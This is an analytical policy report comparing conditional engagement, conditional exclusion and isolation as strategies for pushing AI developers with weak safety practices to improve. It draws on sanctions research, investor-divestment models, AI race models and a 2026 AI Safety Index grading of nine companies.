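# Conditional engagement or isolation: how to influence AI developers with weak safety practices

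## What is being compared, and who counts as a laggard?

Conditional engagement and isolation are two strategies for influencing an AI developer with weak safety practices. Someone who controls something the developer wants, such as advanced chips or access to a market, can offer it in return for better practices or withhold it. Diplomats have long faced the same choice when deciding whether to trade and talk with hostile governments or cut them off, and much of the evidence on what works comes from their experience.

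The choice matters in AI because the companies that build the most capable systems, often called frontier developers, differ widely in how much care they take. Some test each model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon, and publish the results, while others publish almost nothing. The first group also publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

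A laggard developer is a company, or a state that hosts companies, whose safety practices fall well below those of its peers at similar capability. The definition compares developers of similar capability because a company with a weak model has little need for a safety team.

### Four strategies

A firm that sells AI chips could take any of four approaches to a developer that does no serious safety testing. Under conditional engagement, the firm supplies chips if, and for as long as, the developer meets stated safety conditions, such as outside testing before each release. Under conditional exclusion, it refuses to sell until the developer meets them. Unconditional engagement means selling without conditions, in the hope that contact itself will improve the developer's safety practices. Isolation means refusing to sell no matter what the developer does, or without saying what would end the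 refusal.

The most important distinction for this report is whether a developer's treatment depends on its conduct. Under both conditional engagement and conditional exclusion, a developer gets chips if it starts testing and goes without if it doesn't. The two policies therefore create the same incentive, although engagement sounds more generous. Under unconditional engagement or unconditional isolation, the developer gets the same treatment whether or not it tests. Contact might still persuade it, and a shortage of chips might slow it down, but neither policy gives it an incentive to change.

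Whether a developer sees a carrot or a stick depends on its expectations. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, defined rewards and punishments relative to what the other party expected when the attempt to influence it began. A $100 bonus is no reward to someone who expected $200. Similarly, an offer of chips in return for safety testing is a carrot to a developer that never expected any chips, but a regular customer will take the same condition as a threat, even if the two contracts are identical. A developer that receives chips as a reward may come to expect them and plan around them, so the supplier can later threaten to withhold them. A punishment can likewise make a later reward possible. In Baldwin's example, an offer to stop rocking a boat is attractive only to someone whose boat is already rocking.

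Foreign-policy writers often draw the line between engagement and isolation differently. The word "engagement" became popular in the early 1980s, during the dispute over the Reagan administration's policy of "constructive engagement" with South Africa. Haass and O'Sullivan, in *Terms of Engagement* (2000), define it by its reliance on positive incentives. They count lifting a sanction as one of these, so a ban that the target can get lifted can be part of an engagement strategy. In their account, conditional engagement usually deals with a government, while unconditional engagement works through a country's civil society or private sector. The nearest equivalent of unconditional engagement in AI would be contact with a company's researchers rather than a bargain with its executives.

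*Engaging Problem Countries*, a policy brief by O'Sullivan and Haass (2000), offers a practical test for telling isolation from conditional exclusion. It argues that any law imposing sanctions should list what the target must do to have them lifted. A chip ban without such a list is isolation, even if the officials who wrote it hoped that the developer would reform.

### Who holds leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another party's choice by controlling something it values and cannot easily get elsewhere. The second condition is harder to meet. A developer's outside option is the best substitute it has if someone refuses it access. If that substitute is good, the refuser has little leverage, however much the developer wanted the original. Much of the bargaining is over compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. Several kinds of organisation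 besides governments have something to bargain with.

| Who | Can give | Can refuse or take away |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Export licences, public contracts, work with state testing institutes | Licences, contracts, permission to operate in the market |
| Chip makers | Supply, early delivery, engineering help | New shipments, technical support |
| Cloud providers | Rented compute, a route to business customers | Compute, hosting of the developer's models |
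| App stores | A listing, prominent placement | The listing |
| Evaluators (bodies that test or grade models) | Tests, methods, a good result that outsiders believe | Their cooperation or their endorsement |
| Customers | Revenue, a well-known name as a client | Renewal of the contract |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The department used an export-control directive. Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send goods such as advanced chips abroad. The index also reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A party with leverage may therefore want fewer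 safeguards, and a developer may prefer to lose the business rather than comply.

Refusing to deal with a laggard also hurts the party that refuses. A chip maker, for example, loses a sale that a rival may then make. O'Sullivan and Haass describe this problem among states, where an ally can undo the strategy by offering similar benefits without asking for any change.

### Three aims and three causes

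People who agree that a laggard should not get chips may differ on whether the aim is to change its behaviour, limit its capability, or signal disapproval. Sanctions researchers make nearly the same division. *Signal, constrain, and coerce*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, sorts the goals of sanctions into the three in its title and argues that a sanction should be judged against the goal it served. *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* explains that the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and practitioners, separated the same purposes when it built a database of 56 episodes of UN sanctions.

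A measure can achieve one aim and fail at another. Two years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the UK Government's *Deter, disrupt and demonstrate* (2024) estimated that without sanctions Russia would have had over $400 billion more for the war, enough to fund another four years. If the estimate is right, the sanctions greatly limited Russia's capability, but they had not changed its behaviour, since it was still fighting. The strategy aims for both, along with sending a "wider message" to others, and the UK Government (2026) repeated these three aims in its approach to enforcement.

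The aims of restricting a developer's access to AI chips can conflict. If the aim is to change its behaviour, the developer must be able to get chips once it improves, or the promise of access is empty. Limiting its capability means withholding chips however well it tests its models. A restriction meant as a signal may still reach other developers and governments even when the target ignores it. If a policy announces all these purposes at once, the laggard can't tell whether reform would get it anything.

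The right approach also depends on why the developer's safety practices are weak. It may be unwilling, unable or unconvinced. An unwilling developer understands the risk and could act on it, but judges that the delay or expense isn't worth it. Promises and threats suit this case because they can change that judgment. A developer that is unable lacks the staff, methods or internal authority to do better. It needs help, such as testing tools, training and perhaps money, because threats would add a penalty without removing the obstacle. An unconvinced developer thinks the risks are exaggerated or the usual precautions are pointless. Evidence may persuade it, especially test results from its own models, whereas paying it may produce only the appearance of safety.

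Laggards may fall behind for reasons other than unwillingness. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) proposes that when states fall short of their treaty obligations, the reason is very often something other than a deliberate calculation of advantage. Haass and O'Sullivan likewise separate governments that are willing to cooperate from those that are also able to, citing Iranian moderates in the 1990s who had too little political room at home to strike bargains with Europe. Commercial pressure may make such calculation more common among companies than among states. Still, a chip maker or ministry that doesn't find out why a developer lags can easily choose the wrong way to influence it.

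### Grading the developers

The most detailed public comparison of developers is the AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition appeared in July 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, covering topics from risk assessment and current harms to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, against an absolute standard. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

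| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
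| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The three failing companies come from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral), so it is hard to treat weak practice as one country's problem. The widest gap in scores, 0.69 points, is between Google DeepMind and Meta, while only 0.22 points separate Alibaba Cloud, with a D-, from xAI, with an F. The laggards could reasonably be either the three companies that failed or the six below the widest gap.

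The definition also requires similar capability, which narrows the field again. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. The selection rules also guarantee a place to at least one company from Europe. Of the three that failed, xAI is therefore the clearest laggard. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

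Overall grades hide differences between domains. xAI scores higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on safety frameworks because it has published one and they have not. But it fails on current harms, partly because of reports that people used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. Meta ranks fourth overall but scores lower than both Chinese companies on current harms. A supplier that wanted to set conditions would do better to base them on specific practices than on overall grades.

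The grades also offer hints, though only hints, about why these developers lag. Reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, which suggests the company is unconvinced of them. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but reviewers objected to its active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, which looks more like unwillingness. Z.ai defers to Chinese government guidance, an approach one reviewer called "complete passivity", but it answered the survey. Its position could reflect limited means, or a belief that safety rules are the state's job.

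These marks are an imperfect guide to companies' safety practices. The seven reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. The evidence is mostly what companies choose to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify company claims, and that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. For instance, companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, and the marks do not take this spending into account.

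The survey makes this worse, because the five companies that answered it hold the top five places. Companies with good practices may have had more to report, which would be a selection effect, a bias that arises because the cases we observe are not typical. Or answering may have raised their grades. It certainly helped a little, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators.

The institute also has a cause to promote. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a careful developer could decline to sign it. Mistral told Axios that the method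 penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and modify, because those customers build their own safety controls. This objection is somewhat persuasive for the indicator on safeguards that survive modification, but much less so for a missing safety framework, which any company can write. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and they scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

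The Index is still useful for finding laggards, because the gap between the top three and the bottom three is large and much of it is based on things anyone can check, such as whether a framework exists. Small differences in rank deserve little weight.

"Laggard" is a relative term, since even the best company earned a C+. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. None of the nine companies ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help a person cause serious harm, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Even the leaders therefore have little verification, meaning checks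 by someone other than the developer that it has met a safety condition. A laggard that caught up with them would still lack most of this verification.

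## When does conditional access give a developer a reason to change?

Suppose a cloud provider offers a laggard developer a lot of compute on condition that outsiders test each of its models before release. The developer will weigh the cost of the testing against the value of the compute, and will consider how much the testing would improve its chance of getting the compute.

Four quantities describe this choice. V is the value of access to the developer above its outside option, and c is the cost of the safety practice. The chance that the developer gets access is q1 if it complies and q0 if it doesn't. On average, complying is worth V × q1 − c and refusing is worth V × q0, so the developer does better by complying when

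V × (q1 − q0) > c

Take a developer that values access at 100 and would have to spend 30 on the safety practice.

| Policy | q1 | q0 | V × (q1 − q0) | More than 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible conditional offer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 | Yes |
| Isolation | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Unconditional access | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Conditional offer, leaky enforcement | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20 | No |

Under both isolation and unconditional access, the expected gain from testing is 0, because the developer's conduct doesn't affect its chance of access. Under leaky enforcement, the supplier rewards compliance as reliably as under the credible offer, but a developer that ignores the condition still gets access 70% of the time. Testing then adds only 20 in expected value, which is less than its cost of 30. With these numbers, compliance has to raise the chance of access by more than 30 percentage points to give the developer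 a reason to test.

Even a well-run scheme can fail if the developer has a good alternative. If another supplier's chips are nearly as good, V might fall from 100 to 40, and the credible offer would be worth only 28. The supplier can also lower the developer's cost. If it paid for half the testing, c would fall to 15 and even the leaky offer would succeed.

The cost c is net of anything the developer gains by being safer, such as higher fees from customers who want fewer accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The firms bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model. But the provider captures only part of the benefit of its safety spending, so it may spend less than would be best for the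 industry. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the market incentive is probably even weaker because most of the victims would not be customers.

The inequality fits an unwilling developer best. For one that is unable to do the testing, c is effectively higher than any offer.

### When access does more harm than isolation

Providing compute also makes the developer more capable, which is a concern for a supplier that wants to reduce harm. In an example with illustrative numbers, which are not estimates of real risks, a laggard does harm of 0.6 if excluded, 0.4 if it gets access and complies, and 1.2 if it gets access and cheats.

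If a share s of the admitted developers cheat, their average harm is 0.4 × (1 − s) + 1.2 × s, or 0.4 + 0.8s. An isolated developer does 0.6, so conditional access beats isolation only when fewer than a quarter of those admitted cheat. Each developer that cheats does 0.6 more harm than it would have done in isolation, and each one that complies does 0.2 less, so three must comply to offset one that cheats. Developers that refuse the terms are isolated under either policy and don't affect the comparison.

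Leaky enforcement does badly on this measure too. The developer in the earlier example would not comply, and would get access 70% of the time anyway. Its expected harm would be 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.02, compared with 0.6 under isolation. A supplier that can't enforce its conditions may therefore do better to offer nothing.

The break-even share of cheats depends heavily on the assumed harms. If an admitted cheat could do harm of 4.0, one cheat in eighteen would cancel the benefit of conditional access. If the excluded laggard could get most of its compute elsewhere and did harm of 0.9, conditional access would be better than isolation until five in eight cheated. Access to compute elsewhere therefore weakens the case for isolation as well as the supplier's leverage.

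### Threats need promises

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military coercion, that a threat needs a "corresponding assurance" that the pain will not come if the victim complies. The victim must know what the other side wants, and may also need to know what it doesn't want. A ban on chip sales can therefore reduce q0 to zero and still achieve nothing, unless the developer believes that q1 is well above zero.

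Governments may neglect the reward half of the bargain because promises and threats require different planning. Baldwin's 1971 paper *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, which argued that political scientists had studied punishment at length and largely ignored reward, listed this among fourteen ways the two might differ. A government that makes a threat has to plan for refusal, since compliance requires no response from it, whereas one that makes a promise has to be ready to deliver the reward when the other side complies. Officials who have spent months preparing a chip ban may therefore have no plan for lifting it.

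Promises are also expensive when they succeed, whereas threats are expensive when they fail. A chip maker that promises a discount to every developer that passes a safety test pays more with each pass, but a threat to cut off those that fail costs it nothing if they all pass. Baldwin concluded that threats suit demands that most people would meet anyway, which is why governments punish the few who break the law rather than pay the many who obey it. For AI developers, this would favour threats for basic requirements that most already meet, such as publishing a safety framework, and rewards for demanding ones, such as controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm.

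Schelling treated threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic, and so does the inequality, since it includes only the difference that compliance makes. Baldwin objected that people respond to threats and promises differently. Threats tend to produce fear and resistance, and can make the target less cooperative on other matters and later on. He proposed that a promise could come with an assurance that the target would not be punished for refusing. For example, a chip maker could offer extra chips in return for outside testing and guarantee existing orders whatever the developer decides.

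Rewards may also make checking easier. A developer that hopes for a reward has some reason to show what it has done, while one that faces only threats has no reason to comply if it can escape detection. But Baldwin warned that the developer could falsify the evidence, so the supplier would still need its own checks. He drew all fourteen differences from deduction, observation and other disciplines. He offered them as hypotheses to test and had no systematic evidence from politics for them.

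### How rewards invite extortion

A supplier known for rewarding laggards that improve gives other developers a reason to become laggards. Baldwin made this point about anyone known for buying off opponents. He also mentioned the suggestion, perhaps a joke, that poor countries had an incentive to keep a communist threat alive to qualify for American aid. A developer about to hire a safety team might wait until someone offered it chips for doing so.

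Socially responsible investors can similarly end up rewarding polluting companies for delaying cleanup, according to research described by the University of Rochester. The owner of a polluting firm can sell it to an ordinary financial investor, who later sells it to responsible investors at a higher price. Kopytov, one of the researchers, suggests that responsible investors should publicly commit to paying a premium for firms that have already cleaned up.

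The equivalent for AI would be to offer access on the same terms to every developer that meets the standard, including those that met it before the offer existed. This removes the advantage of having been careless. The supplier also has to provide more access, because it now rewards developers that needed no persuading.

### Why senders break their own conditions

The party that sets the conditions, which sanctions researchers call the sender, may not enforce them. It may sell to a developer that has failed the test, because refusing would mean losing the sale after the threat has already failed to work. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds. A chip maker could easily do the same after a poor quarter.

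A sender may also refuse access to a developer that has passed. Once the developer has hired its testers and opened its models to outsiders, the sender has what it asked for, and supplying the promised chips has only downsides for it. A government that fears the developer's capability will be tempted to find a new objection. A developer that foresees this will lower its estimate of q1. In the earlier example, a fall in q1 from 0.9 to 0.4 would cut the value of complying from 70 to 20, and the offer would fail.

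### Investors and dirty industries

Investors who care about pollution face much the same choice as a chip supplier. They can refuse to hold shares in any company in a dirty industry, or hold shares in the companies that reform. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2024) models when each strategy works better.

Their model has one polluting company and one large investor who cares about both profit and pollution. The investor first announces how many shares she will buy if the company's manager takes a corrective action, such as developing clean energy, and how many if he doesn't. The manager then decides whether to act, knowing that the action will reduce the company's value. Next, the company issues new shares to pay for an expansion, and investors trade. Finally, the company earns its returns and pollutes.

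The investor has influence because the other investors dislike risk. When she buys shares, they have to hold fewer, so the price rises and the company raises more money for its expansion. The manager wants a high share price. He takes the corrective action if

x(1) − x(0) ≥ Δ

where x(1) and x(0) are the numbers of shares she buys with and without the action. The threshold Δ rises with the cost of the action and falls when her purchases move the price more. This has the same form as the compliance inequality, in that the difference in treatment must be large enough to cover the cost. An investor who excludes the company whatever it does sets both numbers to zero and gives the manager no reason to act.

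Exclusion nevertheless keeps the company small. In the model, pollution is proportional to the company's size, and corrective action removes a fraction ξ of it. Rewarding reform reduces pollution per unit of output but helps the company produce more. Edmans and colleagues found that the investor should reward reform when ξ is above a threshold and exclude the company when it is below. They suggest that conditional investment may suit fossil fuels, where companies can develop clean energy, and that exclusion may suit controversial weapons, whose manufacturers can do little to make them less harmful.

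The illustrative harm numbers for AI fit this pattern. Access doubles the laggard's harm from 0.6 to 1.2, and the safety practice removes two-thirds of that, leaving 0.4. If the practice removed less than half, isolation would lead to less harm even with full compliance. A supplier should therefore compare how much a condition reduces risk with how much access increases it. Publishing a safety framework would rarely reduce risk enough to justify doubling a developer's compute, but strong protection against model theft might if theft were the main danger.

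#### Profit and credibility

In the model, if the investor can commit to her announced strategy, a stronger profit motive usually makes her more willing to reward reform, because she earns money on the shares she buys. But it also leads her to reward reform when exclusion would have cut pollution more, and expected pollution rises as her interest in profit grows. This is a reason to be wary when a chip maker argues that selling to laggards will make them safer.

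The result can reverse if the investor can't commit in advance. Suppose she cares only about pollution. Once the company has reformed, buying its shares would help it expand, so she won't buy them. The manager knows this and doesn't reform. An investor with a moderate interest in profit can do better, because she will want some shares, and more of them if the company has become cleaner. But if she cares too much about profit, she will buy many shares whether or not the company reforms, and the manager again has no reason to act.

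A government that mainly fears a rival's capability is like the investor who cares only about pollution, so its promise to supply chips is hard to believe. A chip maker has the reverse problem, because everyone believes it wants to sell but may doubt that it would ever refuse. Edmans and colleagues point out that a fund can commit itself by publishing a mandate, because clients may leave and regulators may act if the fund departs from it. A chip supplier would need a comparable penalty for breaking its word.

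#### Poor information and other buyers

Conditional investment also depends on telling real reform from pretence. Edmans and colleagues found that when a rating is correct with probability τ, the reward needed to induce reform is proportional to 1 / (2τ − 1). The same factor appears in the compliance inequality. If a supplier grants access to exactly those developers that pass a test, and the test is correct with probability τ, then q1 = τ and q0 = 1 − τ, so q1 − q0 = 2τ − 1. With V at 100 and c at 30, the test has to be right more than 65% of the time, because at 60% compliance is worth only 20, which is less than c.

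In a revised version of the paper, however, Edmans and colleagues conclude that greater disclosure can work against an investor, because share prices then reflect the costs of reform more fully and managers have less reason to undertake it. This effect depends on share prices, so it matters less for a developer that wants chips.

Other buyers weaken both strategies. When Edmans and colleagues added a trader interested only in profit to their model, that trader bought half of whatever the responsible investor left. The investor then had to promise larger purchases to induce reform, but exclusion weakened even more because it left more shares for the trader to buy. Edmans and colleagues also cite evidence that the availability of other investors and lenders matters in practice. Green and Vallée found in 2024 that coal companies shrank when their banks adopted divestment policies, since few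 other lenders stepped in. By contrast, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found in 1999 that the campaign to exclude companies with ties to South Africa had a negligible effect on their valuations.

Isolation may make a company's conduct worse. The Evidence-Based Investor, reporting on work by Hartzmark and Shue, explains that more expensive capital can make polluting companies pollute more, because it leads them to discount the future more heavily. A developer short of compute could likewise cut long-term safety research before anything that earns money this year. Hartzmark and Shue also conclude that shifting capital between companies in the same industry is more likely to reduce global emissions than moving it between industries. This supports favouring safer developers rather than boycotting AI as a whole.

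The investor model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that harm grows steadily with a company's size and that reform removes a fixed fraction of that harm. With AI, harm might instead jump when more compute gives a developer's models a new dangerous capability, and a safety practice that worked for weaker models might then fail.

### Helping a rival that is behind

A government or AI company that offers help to a developer with weak safety practices often competes with that developer, unlike the investor, who doesn't compete with the company whose shares she buys. That help may also change how everyone else behaves.

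*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. A team can move faster by skimping on safety, but this raises the chance of disaster. The model measures "enmity" between teams on a scale from 0 to 1 (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). At 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as highly as its own, so it has no reason to skimp. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

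According to the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger of an AI race, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. This counts against supplying a developer that would otherwise be too weak to compete, because doing so could add another team to the race. But teams in the paper's model choose their precautions only once, so it can't show what happens as a laggard gradually catches up.

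*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, addresses this question for races between two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a risky technology and may advance by one level each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the third level, the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which measures enmity.

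Stafford and colleagues found that helping a laggard catch up can make the race either safer or more dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and helping it catch up brings it into the race and raises the risk. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning, it will gamble on technology it barely understands. Helping it catch up then makes it more cautious, because it can get the same performance more safely.

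On this account, a capable and hostile laggard would be the best candidate for help, though most governments would choose the opposite. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying the result too generally, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than widening or narrowing the gap. In their model, lower enmity never increased the risk. A state that gains knowledge in the model learns both to build more powerful technology and to use existing technology more safely. Stafford and colleagues think hardware may have similar effects, but chips alone don't teach a developer how to control the models it trains on them.

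Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people to play a race game. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covered 338 participants.

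The most robust result was that players chose Unsafe more often after an opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when behind and less when ahead, but this effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these tests, and looked for such patterns after finding no support for their original predictions about risk levels and risk preferences. The title of their paper therefore overstates the evidence. Another limitation is that the players were individuals in a game where a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk.

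#### Safety knowledge and bargains

Stafford and colleagues found that giving a laggard safety knowledge can backfire, as giving it chips can, although it looks less risky. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, the laggard's best choice can be to hold back when the most powerful available version has between about a 17% and 20% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research reduces that chance to just under 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Further improvements reduce the risk again. Small advances are most likely to backfire when states are holding back because the technology is dangerous. If they are already deploying their most powerful versions, safer technology makes disaster less likely.

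A leader can also share knowledge as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a deal in which the laggard gives up research towards a transformative breakthrough and receives the leader's older discoveries in return. The leader shares one old discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

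A leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to stop research by sharing knowledge when cash would fail. If the leader pays cash, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer mount a serious challenge, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to honour the agreement. A supplier has the most leverage over a laggard with no alternatives, but such a laggard also cannot punish a broken promise.

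For this reason, a deal is sometimes possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides accept the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. If the everyday benefits of AI research are very high, no gap leads to a deal and the race goes ahead.

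Stafford and Trager also found that such a deal can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for instance when the breakthrough is far enough away that secret research would probably not be worthwhile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), however, summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

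## How often do sanctions change a target's behaviour?

A threat to withhold chips from a developer resembles an economic sanction, in which one government cuts off trade or finance with another, or threatens to, in order to change its behaviour. Governments have used sanctions hundreds of times since 1914, and these cases are the largest body of evidence on conditional exclusion. Estimates of the success rate range from about 5% to more than 50%, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as a success and which cases to include.

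### Forty successes or five

The best-known count is by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study from the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank. In the second edition (1990), they counted 40 successes in 115 cases, a rate they gave as 34%.

They gave each case two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the marks and called any score of 9 or more a success, so a case needed at least a 3 on both. This is a fairly generous standard, because a score of 9 means that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal the sender partly achieved.

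In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) applied a stricter test to the 40 successes, and only five passed. A case passed if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation, such as military force, was more credible.

| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Britain retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982 |
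| No meaningful concession | 8 | The United States and the Netherlands kept their policies towards Israel despite Arab sanctions in 1973 |
| A trade dispute, not a political one | 6 | The United States sought compensation from Peru for seized property in 1968 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 | South Africa squeezed Lesotho's economy while also sending commandos across the border |
| Success | 5 | Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem in 1979 |

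Five successes in 115 cases is a success rate of about 4%. Pape also argued that 30 of the cases didn't belong in the study, and leaving them out raises the rate to 6%.

The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how hard some of these judgments are. British and French troops invaded Egypt on 5 November, and the Soviet Union hinted the same day that it could attack Britain with rockets. On 6 November the United States refused Britain the dollar credits it needed to buy oil, and both invaders agreed to a ceasefire. Hufbauer's team counted this as a success for American economic pressure, whereas Pape credited the Soviet threat. He cited a secret telegram that Prime Minister Anthony Eden sent to President Eisenhower on 7 November, which discussed the danger of a major war and did not mention economic pressure.

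Pape's own evidence on the Suez crisis is more mixed than his verdict suggests. After Eisenhower telephoned to demand a ceasefire, Eden told the French prime minister that he couldn't go on without the United States. Later that month, Washington blocked Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund to speed up the withdrawal of its troops. Saying we can't tell whether sanctions changed Britain's behaviour seems fairer than either side's verdict.

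Pape is more convincing on Rhodesia. Britain banned almost all trade with the country in 1965, after its white minority government declared independence, and white rule ended in 1979. But the economy shrank by only 5% in the first year of sanctions and then grew by almost 8% a year from 1967 to 1974. The government's position collapsed later, as the guerrillas fighting it grew from fewer than 100 in the early 1970s to 50,000 by late 1979.

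Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied that Pape had mistaken its purpose. She said it was meant to assess whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, but he had judged it as if it were meant to assess whether they caused one. Pape stood by his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Baldwin has explored the idea that people who disagree about sanctions are often talking about different things, as Elliott and Pape plainly were. A chip supplier that plans to rely on refusal alone should care more about whether sanctions cause an outcome, while one whose refusal would add to pressure from regulators and customers should care more about whether they contribute to it.

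Pape's figure is probably too low, even for the question he asked. He rechecked only the successes, so his corrections could hardly raise the rate. Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, warns of "false negatives", such as cases where sanctions worked but another part of the sender's strategy failed. Pape also left out trade disputes because the target is only trying to maximise its wealth. That makes sense for a study of alternatives to war, but a company deciding whether to accept conditions on chips would often have the same aim.

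The third edition covers 174 cases, which Hufbauer and colleagues split into 204 observations because some had several targets or phases. They counted 70 successes, again 34%. The sender got a reasonably good outcome in 54% of observations, but in many of these the sanctions had contributed little. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* later extended the count to 224 episodes up to 2014 and still found a success rate of about a third. But the United States had become much less successful when acting alone, with 10 successes in 19 attempts before 1970 and only 11 in 54 afterwards.

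### Threats that never became sanctions

Almost all the sanctions in these counts were imposed rather than just threatened, which creates a selection effect. Sanctions hurt both sides, and a target that would rather give in than suffer them has good reason to do so as soon as it faces a credible threat. The targets that end up under sanctions are therefore disproportionately those that had already decided to resist.

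Suppose a government threatens 100 countries with sanctions and 60 comply. It imposes sanctions on the other 40, and 10 of those comply. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25%, although 70 of the 100 countries complied.

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) tested this idea. Threats between governments are often secret, and only five of the cases in the 1990 study had ended before the sender imposed sanctions. Drezner therefore studied disputes in which American law requires officials to make threats openly. He combined three existing collections of cases in which the United States had pressed other countries to lower trade barriers, respect labour standards or protect the environment. A case generally counted as a success only if the target changed its conduct in practice, rather than just promising to.

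| Subject of the dispute | Cases | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The United States won significant concessions in 59% of all these disputes, and more than two-thirds of them ended without sanctions. The difference between threats and sanctions is statistically significant overall, but for trade barriers alone it falls just short of significance, even at a lenient threshold.

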